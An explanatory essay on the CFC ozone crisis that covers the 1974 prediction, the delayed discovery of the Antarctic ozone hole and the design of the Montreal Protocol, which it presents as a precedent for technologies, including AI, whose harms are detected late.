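# The CFC ozone crisis as a precedent for technological risks detected late

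## What CFCs do to ozone, and what was predicted in 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers sold them from the early 1930s as refrigerants, and later as spray-can propellants, foam-blowing agents and solvents. In the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere from roughly 10 to 50 km up, CFCs release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Two chemists predicted this in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring by far more than anyone had forecast, a loss known as the ozone hole. Two years later governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that eventually ended CFC production. People now cite the case as a precedent for technologies whose harms may be detected late, including artificial intelligence.

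### A safe refrigerant

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Sherwood Rowland (1995) put its peak concentration at about one molecule in 100,000, with some 90% of it in the stratosphere. Scientists measure total ozone, all the ozone in the column of air above one point, in Dobson units (DU). A 1 mm layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure is 100 DU, and the global average is about 300 DU, or 3 mm. This ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages plants and animals. Sunlight both makes ozone and breaks it up. Short-wave ultraviolet splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms, a single atom joins another O₂ to make ozone (O₃), and ozone breaks apart when it absorbs ultraviolet. The amount of ozone depends on the balance between these processes, so it falls if something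 speeds up only the breakdown.

CFCs were introduced to replace dangerous refrigerants. Household refrigerators of the 1920s used sulfur dioxide, ammonia, methyl chloride or methyl formate, and a leak could poison the household or start a fire. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* (McLinden and Huber, 2020) describes how General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked its chemist Thomas Midgley to find a fluid that boiled between 0 and −40 °C and was stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Midgley and two colleagues searched the periodic table, ruling out the metals, the noble gases and elements that tended to form toxic or unstable compounds. Eight elements remained, and they noticed that flammability and toxicity decreased towards fluorine. The search was systematic, but it considered only dangers to people near the machine. Commercial production of CFC-12 began in 1931 and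 of CFC-11 a year later.

Stephen Andersen, who later co-chaired the Montreal Protocol's technical panel, recounts in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021) that CFC producers looked for new markets, starting with insecticide sprays for soldiers in the Second World War and moving on to consumer aerosols, solvents for electronics, foams, hospital sterilisation and asthma inhalers. *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Schummer, 2020) puts production of the two main CFCs at about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 and more than 800,000 in 1974.

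### Where the molecules end up

James Lovelock, a British scientist who worked alone from a laboratory at home, had invented a detector that could pick out one part in a trillion. He found CFC-11 in the air over western Ireland and applied for a grant to measure it down the length of the Atlantic. The reviewers turned him down because they thought such a measurement impossible. He told Web of Stories, an archive of filmed interviews, that he built the apparatus anyway for a few hundred pounds, and that the funding agency's staff got him a place on a research ship, the *Shackleton*. On the voyage of 1971–72 he found the gas in every sample, and the amounts implied that roughly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air. This made it very useful for tracing the movement of air, which was what Lovelock wanted it for. In a 1973 paper, he and his co-authors wrote that the compounds posed "no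 conceivable hazard".

Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, asked a different question about the same result, which was where the gas would finally go if nothing was removing it. He added the problem to his yearly proposal to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which agreed provided he paid for the work from his radioactivity budget. Mario Molina, a newly arrived postdoctoral researcher, chose it from several available topics. Neither man knew much about the atmosphere. They finished in about four months and sent a paper to *Nature* in January 1974.

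Molina and Rowland first ruled out the usual ways that gases are removed from the lower atmosphere. Coloured molecules such as chlorine gas absorb visible light and fall apart, polar ones such as hydrogen chloride dissolve in rain, and almost anything with a carbon–hydrogen bond oxidises. CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve in water and have no such bond. The inertness that made them safe in a kitchen therefore keeps them intact until they happen to drift up to 25 or 30 km, above most of the ozone. There, ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 220 nanometres breaks off a chlorine atom. A CFC molecule released at the top of the atmosphere would last a few weeks at most, but the average one lasts for decades because only a tiny share of CFCs is high enough to be broken apart at any moment.

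The free chlorine atom then enters a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first step, the chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the ClO reacts with a single oxygen atom, forming O₂ and freeing the chlorine to start again. The net reaction is O₃ + O → 2 O₂, so each cycle removes an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that could have formed another. Competing reactions rarely interrupt the cycle. Rowland estimated that a chlorine atom was about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane. The methane reaction ties up the chlorine as hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release it. The cycle ends permanently when the chlorine sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out. By then it has destroyed about 100,000 ozone molecules.

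In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already worked out the cycle by which chlorine destroys ozone, while studying chlorine from volcanoes and space-shuttle exhaust. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a far larger source, with production then approaching a million tonnes a year.

### What a long lifetime costs

If a gas disappears at a constant rate of 1/τ per year, where τ is its lifetime, the share left t years after emissions stop is e^(−t/τ). CFC-12 has a lifetime of roughly 100 years, so about 61% (e^(−0.5)) remains after 50 years and 37% after 100. CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years, so about 37% (e^(−1)) remains after 50 years and 14% after 100.

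Worldwide CFC use had been rising by about 10% a year up to 1974, according to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, in the magazine Resources. At that rate the total ever released doubles about every seven years, so finding the harm seven years late means roughly twice as much gas in the air, most of which will still be there when the people who found the harm have retired. A government therefore can't wait for visible damage, act, and expect the damage to fade quickly, as it could with a pollutant that lasts for weeks. There is a further lag while gas already released drifts upward. The formula also understates the problem, because emissions continue after production stops. Old equipment goes on leaking at rates nobody knows well, and the lifetimes are themselves uncertain, according to *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions*.

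### What "unforeseen" covers

The CFC ozone crisis was only partly unforeseen. For forty years, nobody asked what CFCs would do to ozone. The 1974 prediction was right in its main point, but no model included the polar loss.

Human emissions had begun to damage the ozone layer well before the 1974 prediction. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) ran a climate and chemistry model 16 times over the years from 1950, with slightly different starting conditions, to see how much ozone varies naturally. They found that today's satellites could have distinguished the human-caused trend from this variation by 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where the loss was small but the natural variation was even smaller. The main cause at that date was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, and CFCs contributed considerably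 less.

No such satellites existed, and measurements of total ozone in the 1950s would not have revealed the loss, because natural variation was at least twice as large. The loss therefore could not realistically have been measured earlier. An earlier calculation is more plausible, since Molina and Rowland worked almost entirely from published data, but several of the laboratory measurements they needed had appeared only in 1973, the same year as Lovelock's survey. They could perhaps have made the calculation a few years sooner, but nobody could have made it in 1931.

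The 1974 prediction held up well. In 1975, balloons collected air samples from the stratosphere, and the concentration of CFC-11 in them fell with altitude much as the two chemists had calculated. They had also calculated atmospheric lifetimes of 40 to 55 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. The lifetimes Rowland later reported from two decades of measurements, 50 and 102 years, fall within those ranges.

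Predictions of how much ozone would be lost varied widely. Michael McElroy of Harvard expected a 10% loss within 15 years, according to *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). In September 1976 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at 2 to 20%, with a best guess of 7% and only 3.5% after 50 years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a later panel raised the figure to 16.5%, with half of the loss within 30 years, and that a British government report called such estimates doubtful. By 1982 the Academy's estimate had returned to 5 to 7%, according to McLinden and Huber. In *Interview with Susan Solomon* (Drollette, 2023), the atmospheric chemist remembers the forecast as a few percent in a hundred years, which is consistent with the 1976 and 1982 figures but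 not the others.

The predictions fluctuated partly because scientists revised the reaction rates and partly because most models treated the atmosphere as a single column that varied only with height. The international ozone assessment of 1985 noted that the predictions also depended heavily on how levels of methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide changed in the meantime.

Forecasters were more consistent about where the loss would appear first. The two-step cycle works best at altitudes of 35 to 40 km, and a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) working group noted that the predicted percentage loss in the upper stratosphere was several times that in total ozone. In 1982 scientists writing for the National Academies complained that research had focused too narrowly on total ozone and neglected changes by altitude and latitude.

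None of these forecasts predicted the Antarctic loss. It happened low in the stratosphere, where single oxygen atoms are too rare for the 1974 cycle to destroy much ozone, and it depended on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. Molina and Rowland had noted in their paper that they left out reactions on particles because almost nothing was known about them, but the effect of these reactions surprised them too.

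### A boycott before any measured loss

The paper drew little notice until September 1974, when its authors spoke at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and the industry attacked their work. Andersen thinks the attack made the work news. An industry committee denied every link in the argument and pointed to volcanoes as a natural cause; Schummer judges most of these counter-arguments very poor by scientific standards. DuPont, the largest US producer, promised to stop production if credible evidence of harm appeared, which left room for a long dispute over what counted as credible. The industry also funded some real research. Nineteen companies set up a panel that paid for atmospheric studies, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*.

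Because Rowland had called for a ban on CFC sprays, almost no university chemistry department would invite him to speak for nearly a decade, according to a New Statesman article published after his death (2012). Lovelock thought Rowland was going too far. As late as 1980 Lovelock still argued that a ban was premature, though he did not deny that there might be a danger.

American shoppers turned away from CFC sprays before the argument was settled. Worldwide use fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, entirely because of the drop in the United States, while most of Europe kept using the sprays. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Resources put the depletion already caused at 0.5%, or about 1.5 DU, compared with natural swings of 5%, or 15 DU, in either direction. The switch was easier because shoppers gave up little. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair products accounted for over half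 of worldwide releases, and a roll-on deodorant worked as well as a spray. Home refrigerators, which people would have missed, accounted for less than 1%.

The Academy's 1976 committee accepted the theory but advised the government that it could wait up to two years for better data. It calculated that halving CFC use in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one percent. Federal agencies still announced a phase-out within weeks, and the ban on non-essential CFC sprays took effect in 1978. The committee's calculation was reasonable for the ozone loss its models predicted, but it did not account for losses they failed to predict. With a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a century, those losses are the larger part of the risk of waiting.

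### Did chemists have a duty to look?

Schummer argues that scientists have a special duty to search for dangers and warn of them, even those they did nothing to cause, because they can recognise dangers that other people cannot. He bases this on the duty to rescue, under which someone who sees a person drowning, can swim and risks only their clothes ought to go in. He also asks what would have happened if doctors had first noticed a rise in skin cancer, and years of research had then traced it to CFCs. He thinks people would have demanded to know why no chemist had checked CFCs before they went on sale.

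Schummer's argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to rescue to a duty to search. A bystander can see the swimmer, but Schummer himself says that before 1974 no chemist would have imagined that a compound could have the property of destroying ozone, and on his own account the duty binds only those able to foresee the danger. He also concedes that the search has no natural end, since chemists would have to test every combination of substances under every condition and would do nothing else. He proposes starting where one suspects the greatest harm, but Lovelock had the data and the skill and suspected nothing. Rowland also found that giving a warning had worse consequences for him than a rescuer's wet clothes. And when a duty belongs to every scientist, no particular scientist is responsible for carrying it out, which is the usual reason for setting up an office to do the job. Schummer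 distrusts such offices as too rigid for truly new hazards. He may be right, but without them the search is left to whoever happens to be curious.

In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Solomon recommends the narrower rule of looking twice at any compound that does not occur naturally, especially one that lasts a long time in the air. This rule is not open to the same objections, because people can apply it without thinking of ozone. By 1973 it was public knowledge that CFCs were synthetic, that factories made them by the hundred thousand tonnes, and that nearly all of the gas was still in the atmosphere, which was reason enough to ask where it was going. The duty to ask would fall first on the companies selling the gas, whose responsibility Schummer mentions and then sets aside.

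## How the ozone hole was found, and why it took years

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley, on the Antarctic coast, was falling steeply each spring. Their paper, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, correctly attributed the fall to chlorine but was wrong about how chlorine destroyed the ozone. The fall had begun in the late 1970s, and by the time the paper appeared, a Japanese scientist and a team at NASA had also seen very low ozone over Antarctica.

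### The Halley record

The Survey had measured total ozone at Halley since 1957 with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a hand-operated instrument that compares ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with ones it absorbs weakly. The October value first dropped below 200 DU in 1983, according to *What did NASA know?* (2017), a reconstruction of the discovery by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt. By 1984 the spring ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* by UKRI, the British state research funder. The earlier level was therefore roughly 300 DU. Forecasters at the time expected total ozone worldwide to fall by about 1%, or 3 DU, a decade. Halley had lost about 100 DU in less than ten years, although only in spring.

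The Survey could check Halley's readings against those from a second station, Faraday, about 1,000 miles to the north-west. Faraday lies on the margin of the polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates Antarctic air in winter. Ozone was falling there too, but by less. Susan Solomon, the atmospheric chemist who later worked out the cause, told the Future of Life Institute that the British group decided to publish because of this result.

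Their paper began by criticizing the existing forecasts, which came from one-dimensional models calculated for a latitude of 30° N but were accepted by default as estimates for the whole globe. They argued that the circulation of the lower stratosphere had apparently not changed, so the cause was probably chemical. They suggested that the long Antarctic cold and the unusual way sunlight reaches the polar stratosphere made it uniquely sensitive to rising chlorine. All of this held up, but they wrongly thought that chlorine acted mainly by altering the ratio of two nitrogen gases, NO₂ and NO. They also plotted CFC concentrations upside down beside the ozone values, so that the two curves fell together. The match was striking but weak as evidence, since anything that had risen steadily since the 1970s would have matched about as well.

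### Paper sheets and a doubted instrument

The first delay was clerical, because when Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, years of ozone readings existed only in handwriting. He describes clearing this backlog in *Jon Shanklin* (1999), an American Institute of Physics oral-history interview. Typists entering the numbers confused ones with sevens. Observers in Antarctica had sometimes recorded the time from the station's kitchen clock instead of universal time, or read a dial setting of 980 as 1020. Shanklin had to work out each mistake from the surrounding readings, on a computer that could take half an hour to compile a program.

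Shanklin started with recent years and worked backwards, while Farman had already processed the 1960s data, so for some time nobody had a continuous curve. The public was worried that Concorde's exhaust or spray cans might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and planned to reassure visitors at an open day by showing that the latest values matched the old ones, but they didn't. He later plotted the lowest spring values over the whole record, and by his account this plot convinced Farman that the fall was real.

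Farman had been doubtful. According to the Future of Life Institute, he saw a drop of around 40% in 1982 and suspected that the cold had affected his instrument. He also reasoned that NASA, with thousands of measurements from all over the world, would have reported such a loss, so he ordered a new instrument and waited another year. Shanklin contradicted the part about the instrument in an interview, saying that the Survey had bought the new one, number 123, so that it could bring the old ones home in turn for overhaul, not because of low readings. He took it to Halley in the southern summer of 1981–82 and ran it beside the old one, number 31, for two weeks.

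He is the better witness here because he carried the instrument. His account also shows that it was reasonable to suspect an instrument. Number 123 had prisms of a new material, and when he set it up outdoors on the snow at −12 °C, he found that the manufacturer's temperature correction was badly off. After he fixed the correction, the two instruments agreed, so a faulty instrument was an unlikely explanation from early 1982 onwards. Farman's trust in NASA would have been harder to shake, because he could test it only by asking the agency.

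### A letter, a poster and the wrong offices

Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite data, describe the events from NASA's side in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre that Halley was recording about 200 DU. He asked whether satellites could confirm this and whether the eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón the year before might be responsible. Wallops flew balloons and rockets, while the satellite team worked at another centre, Goddard, in Maryland. A manager replied in late November that he had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone, but there is no record that the colleague contacted Goddard.

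According to Bhartia and McPeters, sending the letter to the right person would not have helped immediately, because Goddard had not yet processed that spring's data. They add that the satellite record contained Antarctic values of 200 DU from as early as 1970, so the figure alone would not have surprised anyone. That is a fair point about the letter, which reported a low value but did not describe a decline over many years.

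In a comment under Schmidt's article, Shanklin says he also put the question to the people who handled satellite comparisons, and that "fortunately" they never replied, presumably because a reply might have deprived the British of their discovery. He says NASA already had an arrangement with the Survey under which staff at the British stations took extra readings as the satellite passed over. They sent the readings by radio telex to Cambridge, which forwarded them to NASA. If he is right, somebody at NASA was receiving British ozone measurements while the team that needed them did not know they existed.

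The Japanese also had low readings. Shigeru Chubachi measured ozone at Syowa station through 1982 and found about 200 DU on many days that spring, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA. He presented the results in a poster at a 1984 conference in Greece. Martin Heimann, another commenter on Schmidt's article, writes that people there told Chubachi to go home and check his calibration. Chubachi had only one year of data and no explanation for it. He published in conference proceedings and a Japanese institute's memoirs, which few ozone researchers read. Scientists understood what he had found only after the British paper came out.

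### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had carried two ultraviolet ozone instruments since October 1978. Within a year contaminants had settled on their optics, and an international panel judged the instruments unfit for tracking changes as small as the models predicted. NASA did not find a correction for total ozone until about 1983. The agency's computers were slow and it had no digital links for moving the data, so processing ran nearly nine months behind. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 data in June 1984; Schmidt says the work started in August.

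The software then flagged much of the Antarctic data as unreliable. It calculated ozone from the instruments' measurements of sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and a small error in those measurements could produce a large error in the result. To limit such errors, the software started from 21 standard profiles, which are typical patterns of how ozone varies with height. The profiles were built from earlier measurements and covered totals from 200 to 650 DU, so none suited a value far outside that range.

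Schmidt puts the flagging threshold at 180 DU, which is consistent with a lowest profile of 200 DU. He also writes that nobody had observed a value below 200 DU before 1983. Bhartia and McPeters's "200 DU" readings from 1970 onwards are only just compatible with that claim.

The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but its readings for the rest of the world looked normal. The team then compared its readings with those of an instrument on the ground. The shared international archive, kept in Canada, held data from the American station at the South Pole but none from Halley. The South Pole station had a good reputation, and its figures for October 1983 were about 300 DU, a normal value and roughly twice what the satellite showed. Those figures were wrong because the operator had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the South Pole group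 withdrew them in 1986.

So the NASA team waited for the following Antarctic spring. In October 1984 the South Pole station sent the team new measurements directly, and they agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the next August, but the British paper appeared between the submission and the conference.

### Did NASA's software throw the hole away?

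In the popular story, NASA's software discarded the low values as errors, and nobody there knew until the British paper prompted them to recheck the data. Schmidt admits he has told it that way many times. Farman also told a version of it in interviews for the British Library, which a reader quotes under Schmidt's article. He said the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and nobody had written a message to report this. He complained that NASA would spend millions on launching a satellite but would not pay "one person's salary just simply to look at what comes back". He acknowledged that NASA had kept the data.

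Bhartia and McPeters reply that staff noticed the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They are defending their own team more than thirty years later, but the December 1984 abstract, published five months before the British paper, supports them. Farman himself recalled that NASA knew by about January 1985. The popular story is therefore wrong on its main point, that nobody was looking.

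Farman's complaint applies more strongly to what the team did next. Bhartia and McPeters say it was common practice at NASA to hold back a strange result until another measurement confirmed it, which is sensible enough. But when data from the one station they checked didn't match their result, the team waited for another spring. Asking who else had a Dobson instrument in Antarctica would have led them to Halley and Syowa. Schmidt blames poor communication between isolated groups of researchers. Farman similarly blamed the gulf between people who wrote papers and people who made observations, and he included himself in the criticism.

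The flag also explains only part of the delay. Most of the fall at Halley, from about 300 DU to about 200, lay inside the range that the software accepted. The satellite had been recording a decline since 1978, and the early part probably went unflagged. In Prague the team showed two maps for 3 October, four years apart, and the loss over Antarctica was obvious. Nobody had made such a comparison sooner because scientists were looking for the first damage much higher in the atmosphere, and expected changes in total ozone to stay undetectable for a decade or more. A better warning message might have saved some months in 1984. To find the hole before that, someone would have had to compare ozone readings from successive Antarctic springs with no particular reason to do so.

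Rowland borrowed one of the maps and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it that November.

### How scientists established the cause

The maps confirmed that the loss was real and covered the continent, but two natural explanations had not been ruled out. One was that air low in ozone was rising from below each spring. The other was that the loss came from the solar cycle, the roughly eleven-year rise and fall in the sun's activity, which can affect ozone through reactive nitrogen formed high in the atmosphere. The Spectator (1987) reported that the idea of a natural cause had considerable support among industrial producers.

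The British already had evidence against both air movement and the solar cycle as causes of the ozone loss. Their upper-air observations showed no shift in winds or temperatures over the five years of steepest loss, and their ozone record covered more than one solar cycle. Farman remembered that people still told him it was all air movement. Shanklin adds that the satellite researchers used data only from 1976 onwards, too short a period to rule out a solar cause.

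Solomon, then 29, tried to make a computer model of atmospheric chemistry produce an ozone hole. She added reactive nitrogen from the aurora and changes in air movement, but neither worked. Then she remembered that some chemists, while measuring reaction rates in glass flow tubes, had seen chlorine compounds disappear in what looked like a new reaction between gases. The reaction was actually happening on the glass, and the chemists lost interest because everyone assumed that the stratosphere had no surfaces. But cloud particles have surfaces, and explorers had been seeing clouds in the polar stratosphere for over a century. Satellite observations of these clouds had appeared a few years earlier.

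Most chlorine in the stratosphere is locked up in two compounds that leave ozone alone, hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). They do not react with each other as gases. Solomon proposed in 1986, in a paper with Rowland and two others, that they do react on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which form when the temperature falls below about −78 °C:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

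The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up during the dark winter. When the sun returns in spring, even weak light splits it into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The hole forms in spring because the reactions need cold first and then light.

With these reactions included, the model lost about 30% of its ozone over Antarctica. One step was still wrong. With single oxygen atoms so scarce at the height of the hole, something else had to free the chlorine from chlorine monoxide (ClO). Solomon had ClO reacting with HO₂, a fragment formed from water vapour. In 1987 chemists found that the main route is for two ClO molecules to combine:

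2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The net result is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, which leaves both chlorine atoms free to react again. Because two ClO molecules have to collide, the rate of ozone loss rises with the square of their concentration. In the Nobel Foundation's interview *Paul J. Crutzen* (2000), Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, explained that the stratosphere held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, so this route destroyed ozone at about 36 times the natural rate. This relationship also helps explain why the hole seemed to appear suddenly. When chlorine was at twice its natural level, the rate was only a ninth of what it later became.

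In August 1986 Solomon went to Antarctica to test the competing explanations. Her group used mirrors on a roof to direct moonlight into a spectrograph, which splits light into its wavelengths, and looked for the wavelengths that chlorine dioxide absorbs. This gas is closely related to ClO, and its presence is a sign that chlorine has left its inactive forms. They found about 100 times as much as expected from standard chemistry. Solomon did not think the moonlight readings were enough, but she became more confident when scattered sunlight also showed the gas and the difference between the two readings matched what the chemistry required. Another group on the expedition measured microwave emission from ClO itself and found high levels of it.

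Upwelling air could have thinned the ozone, but it would not have released reactive chlorine. In 1987 NASA flew aircraft from Chile into the hole and measured ClO by a third method, using lasers. Schmidt calls the campaign's results definitive. The flights were in the same season as the final treaty negotiations in Montreal, so diplomats had to decide before the scientists published.

### How narrow was the margin?

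UKRI cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later if the British had missed the hole. Schmidt thinks that NASA, the South Pole group or the Japanese would soon have found it, with a similar effect on the negotiations. The dates support Schmidt's view. NASA had already submitted its abstract, and its scientists showed their maps in Prague three months after the British paper. They would have lacked Halley's long record, and without it the solar explanation might have survived longer. That could have delayed the treaty by a year or two, but a ten-year delay is hard to explain.

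Andersen used the same figures in his warning to the Future of Life Institute, but he applied them to the 1974 prediction. He says the result would have been catastrophic if the prediction had come five or ten years later, because testing the theory, negotiating a treaty and replacing the chemicals all took time. "Catastrophic" may be too strong, because a delay of ten years seems unlikely. Research on aircraft exhaust had already led chemists to study the stratosphere, and two of them had worked out the chlorine cycle by 1973. But the later discoveries did rely on the prediction. Shanklin compared his ozone values because people were worried about spray cans, and Solomon could draw on a decade of laboratory work on chlorine. Without the prediction, Halley's instrument would still have recorded the fall in ozone, but scientists would have started the search for a cause with almost nothing.

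Crutzen thought the greatest luck came much earlier, when industry chose chlorine for its refrigerants. He believed it could as easily have chosen bromine, which is almost 100 times as destructive to ozone, atom for atom. Rockström (2021), in *Obituary for Paul J. Crutzen*, recounts Crutzen's argument that bromine would have produced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons, very probably before anyone knew enough to explain it. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) said that nobody had thought about the atmospheric effects of releasing either element before 1974, and concluded that "mankind has been extremely lucky". His date is slightly late for chlorine, given the work done on it in 1973, but CFCs had been on sale for forty years by then.

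A reader of Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) objected that DuPont used chlorine because it was cheaper, so chance had nothing to do with it. The reader is right about the history, but Crutzen's point still holds. Bromine's price was unrelated to its effect on ozone, and if bromine had been cheaper, nobody in 1930 would have known a reason to pay more for chlorine.

If CFCs had arrived a century earlier, people might have noticed more sunburn and failing crops, spreading from high latitudes, without knowing why. Nobody knew that the ozone layer existed until 1913, and the chemistry of its destruction was far beyond nineteenth-century science. This scenario is less plausible than the one about bromine, because the industry that makes a product on this scale also tends to produce the means of studying it. Chemists did not isolate fluorine until 1886, and a mass market for refrigerators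 had to wait for electricity in the home. Still, the timing matched only loosely. Gordon Dobson built his first ozone instruments in the 1920s, only a few years before CFCs went on sale, and he built them to understand the weather.

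## How the Montreal Protocol ended CFC production

Governments were negotiating over CFCs before they knew about the ozone hole. On 22 March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a framework treaty that committed its members to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. The Halley paper, which reported the hole, came out two months later. On 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the hole, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs.

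### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the hole directly influenced the signing. Stephen Andersen, an economist whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hired in 1986 to prepare for the negotiations, told the Future of Life Institute that scientists were advising the diplomats to wait, because the hole might have a cause other than CFCs. He still thinks the hole sped up the process, mainly through industry. Companies that used CFCs had believed the producers' assurances of safety, and when the hole appeared they panicked and started looking for alternatives. Solomon gives more credit to the public, who could see the loss on the satellite maps.

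The treaty's wording supports those who doubt that the Antarctic ozone hole drove the agreement. Its preamble refers to ozone depletion in general and to "precautionary measures", and does not mention Antarctica. The size of the cut also supports them. The treaty called for halving CFC use over about a decade, while the EPA calculated at the time that a cut of roughly 85% was needed just to stop CFC levels in the air from rising. Diplomats who believed that CFCs had already destroyed a third of the spring ozone over Antarctica would probably not have accepted a 50% cut.

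The ozone hole more clearly influenced later decisions to tighten the protocol. In 1990, after scientists had established the hole's cause, the parties agreed in London to end CFC production by 2000. Two years later they moved the deadline for industrial countries up to 1996. Andersen says that by 1990 he rarely met anyone in industry who still disputed the science.

### What the parties signed

The original text, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), covers five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. It weights each gas by how much ozone it destroys compared with the same mass of CFC-11. The solvent CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country got the same credit for cutting 10 tonnes of CFC-11 as for cutting 12.5 tonnes of CFC-113. Countries could therefore start with the uses they found easiest to drop.

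The limits applied to both production and consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. Industrial countries had to hold CFCs at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut them to 20% below those levels from July 1993 and 50% below from July 1998. For halons, the treaty required only a freeze, starting in 1992. The 50% cut in CFCs would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties present, accounting for two-thirds of the parties' consumption, voted against it.

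The protocol made it easier to tighten limits on gases already listed than to add new ones. Tightening a limit took a two-thirds vote by parties that together accounted for half of total consumption, and the decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a gas required an amendment, which each country had to ratify. Andersen calls this approach "start and strengthen", and the parties have used both routes many times. A consolidated text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), has separate control articles for several other families of chemicals, including the fumigant methyl bromide and two generations of CFC substitutes.

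The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven parties, representing two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. Britain and several other European states ratified together on 16 December 1988, and the treaty came into force on 1 January 1989. In 2009 the protocol and the Vienna Convention became the first environmental treaties that every country in the world had joined.

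### How a trade ban changes the sums

A country that stayed outside the treaty would still benefit from the ozone that others saved, and could go on making CFCs to sell. Article 4 was meant to prevent this by restricting trade with non-members. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the listed gases from non-members. From 1993, any gas an industrial country exported to a non-member counted as part of the exporter's own consumption, and developing-country members could not export to non-members at all. Members were then to ban imports of products containing CFCs. Article 4 also provided for a possible ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113, but the parties later judged this impractical. The current version, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, extends the import ban to chemicals added to the list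 later.

If a country had not signed the protocol but kept to its limits and reported its data, the parties could exempt it from the trade ban. The ban therefore penalised uncontrolled CFC use rather than the failure to sign alone.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions can make countries unwilling to be left out of a treaty that none of them wanted to join first. Some invented numbers show why no country wants to join first. Suppose cutting CFCs costs each of ten identical countries 5, and each country's cut is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all ten cut, each gains 10 and pays 5, so each is better off by 5. But whatever the others do, a country that cuts pays 5 and gains only 1 from its own cut, which leaves it 4 worse off than if it hadn't, so no country cuts.

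Now suppose that whenever one country is in the treaty and another is not, each loses 1 in trade. If *k* other countries are already members, an outsider gains *k* from their cuts and loses *k* in trade, for a net of 0. A country that joins gains *k* + 1 from the cuts, pays 5, and loses 9 − *k* in trade with the countries still outside, for a net of 2*k* − 13.

| Other countries already in | Result of staying out | Result of joining |
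|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −13 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 |

A country gains by joining once seven others have joined, and the gain grows with each new member. But under the ban, a country that joins alone loses 13 instead of 4. The entry-into-force rule matters because early ratifiers risk nothing if the treaty binds nobody until eight countries have ratified it. The eighth ratification brings the treaty into force and leaves every member better off by 1, which gives the last two countries good reason to follow. The protocol's actual threshold was weighted by consumption, which ensured that the early members included the big users whose trade other countries could least do without.

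The threat of a trade ban works only if members would carry it out even though they would lose trade too. Barrett thinks they would have, because without the ban CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty, and members would have lost business while the ozone layer was still being depleted.

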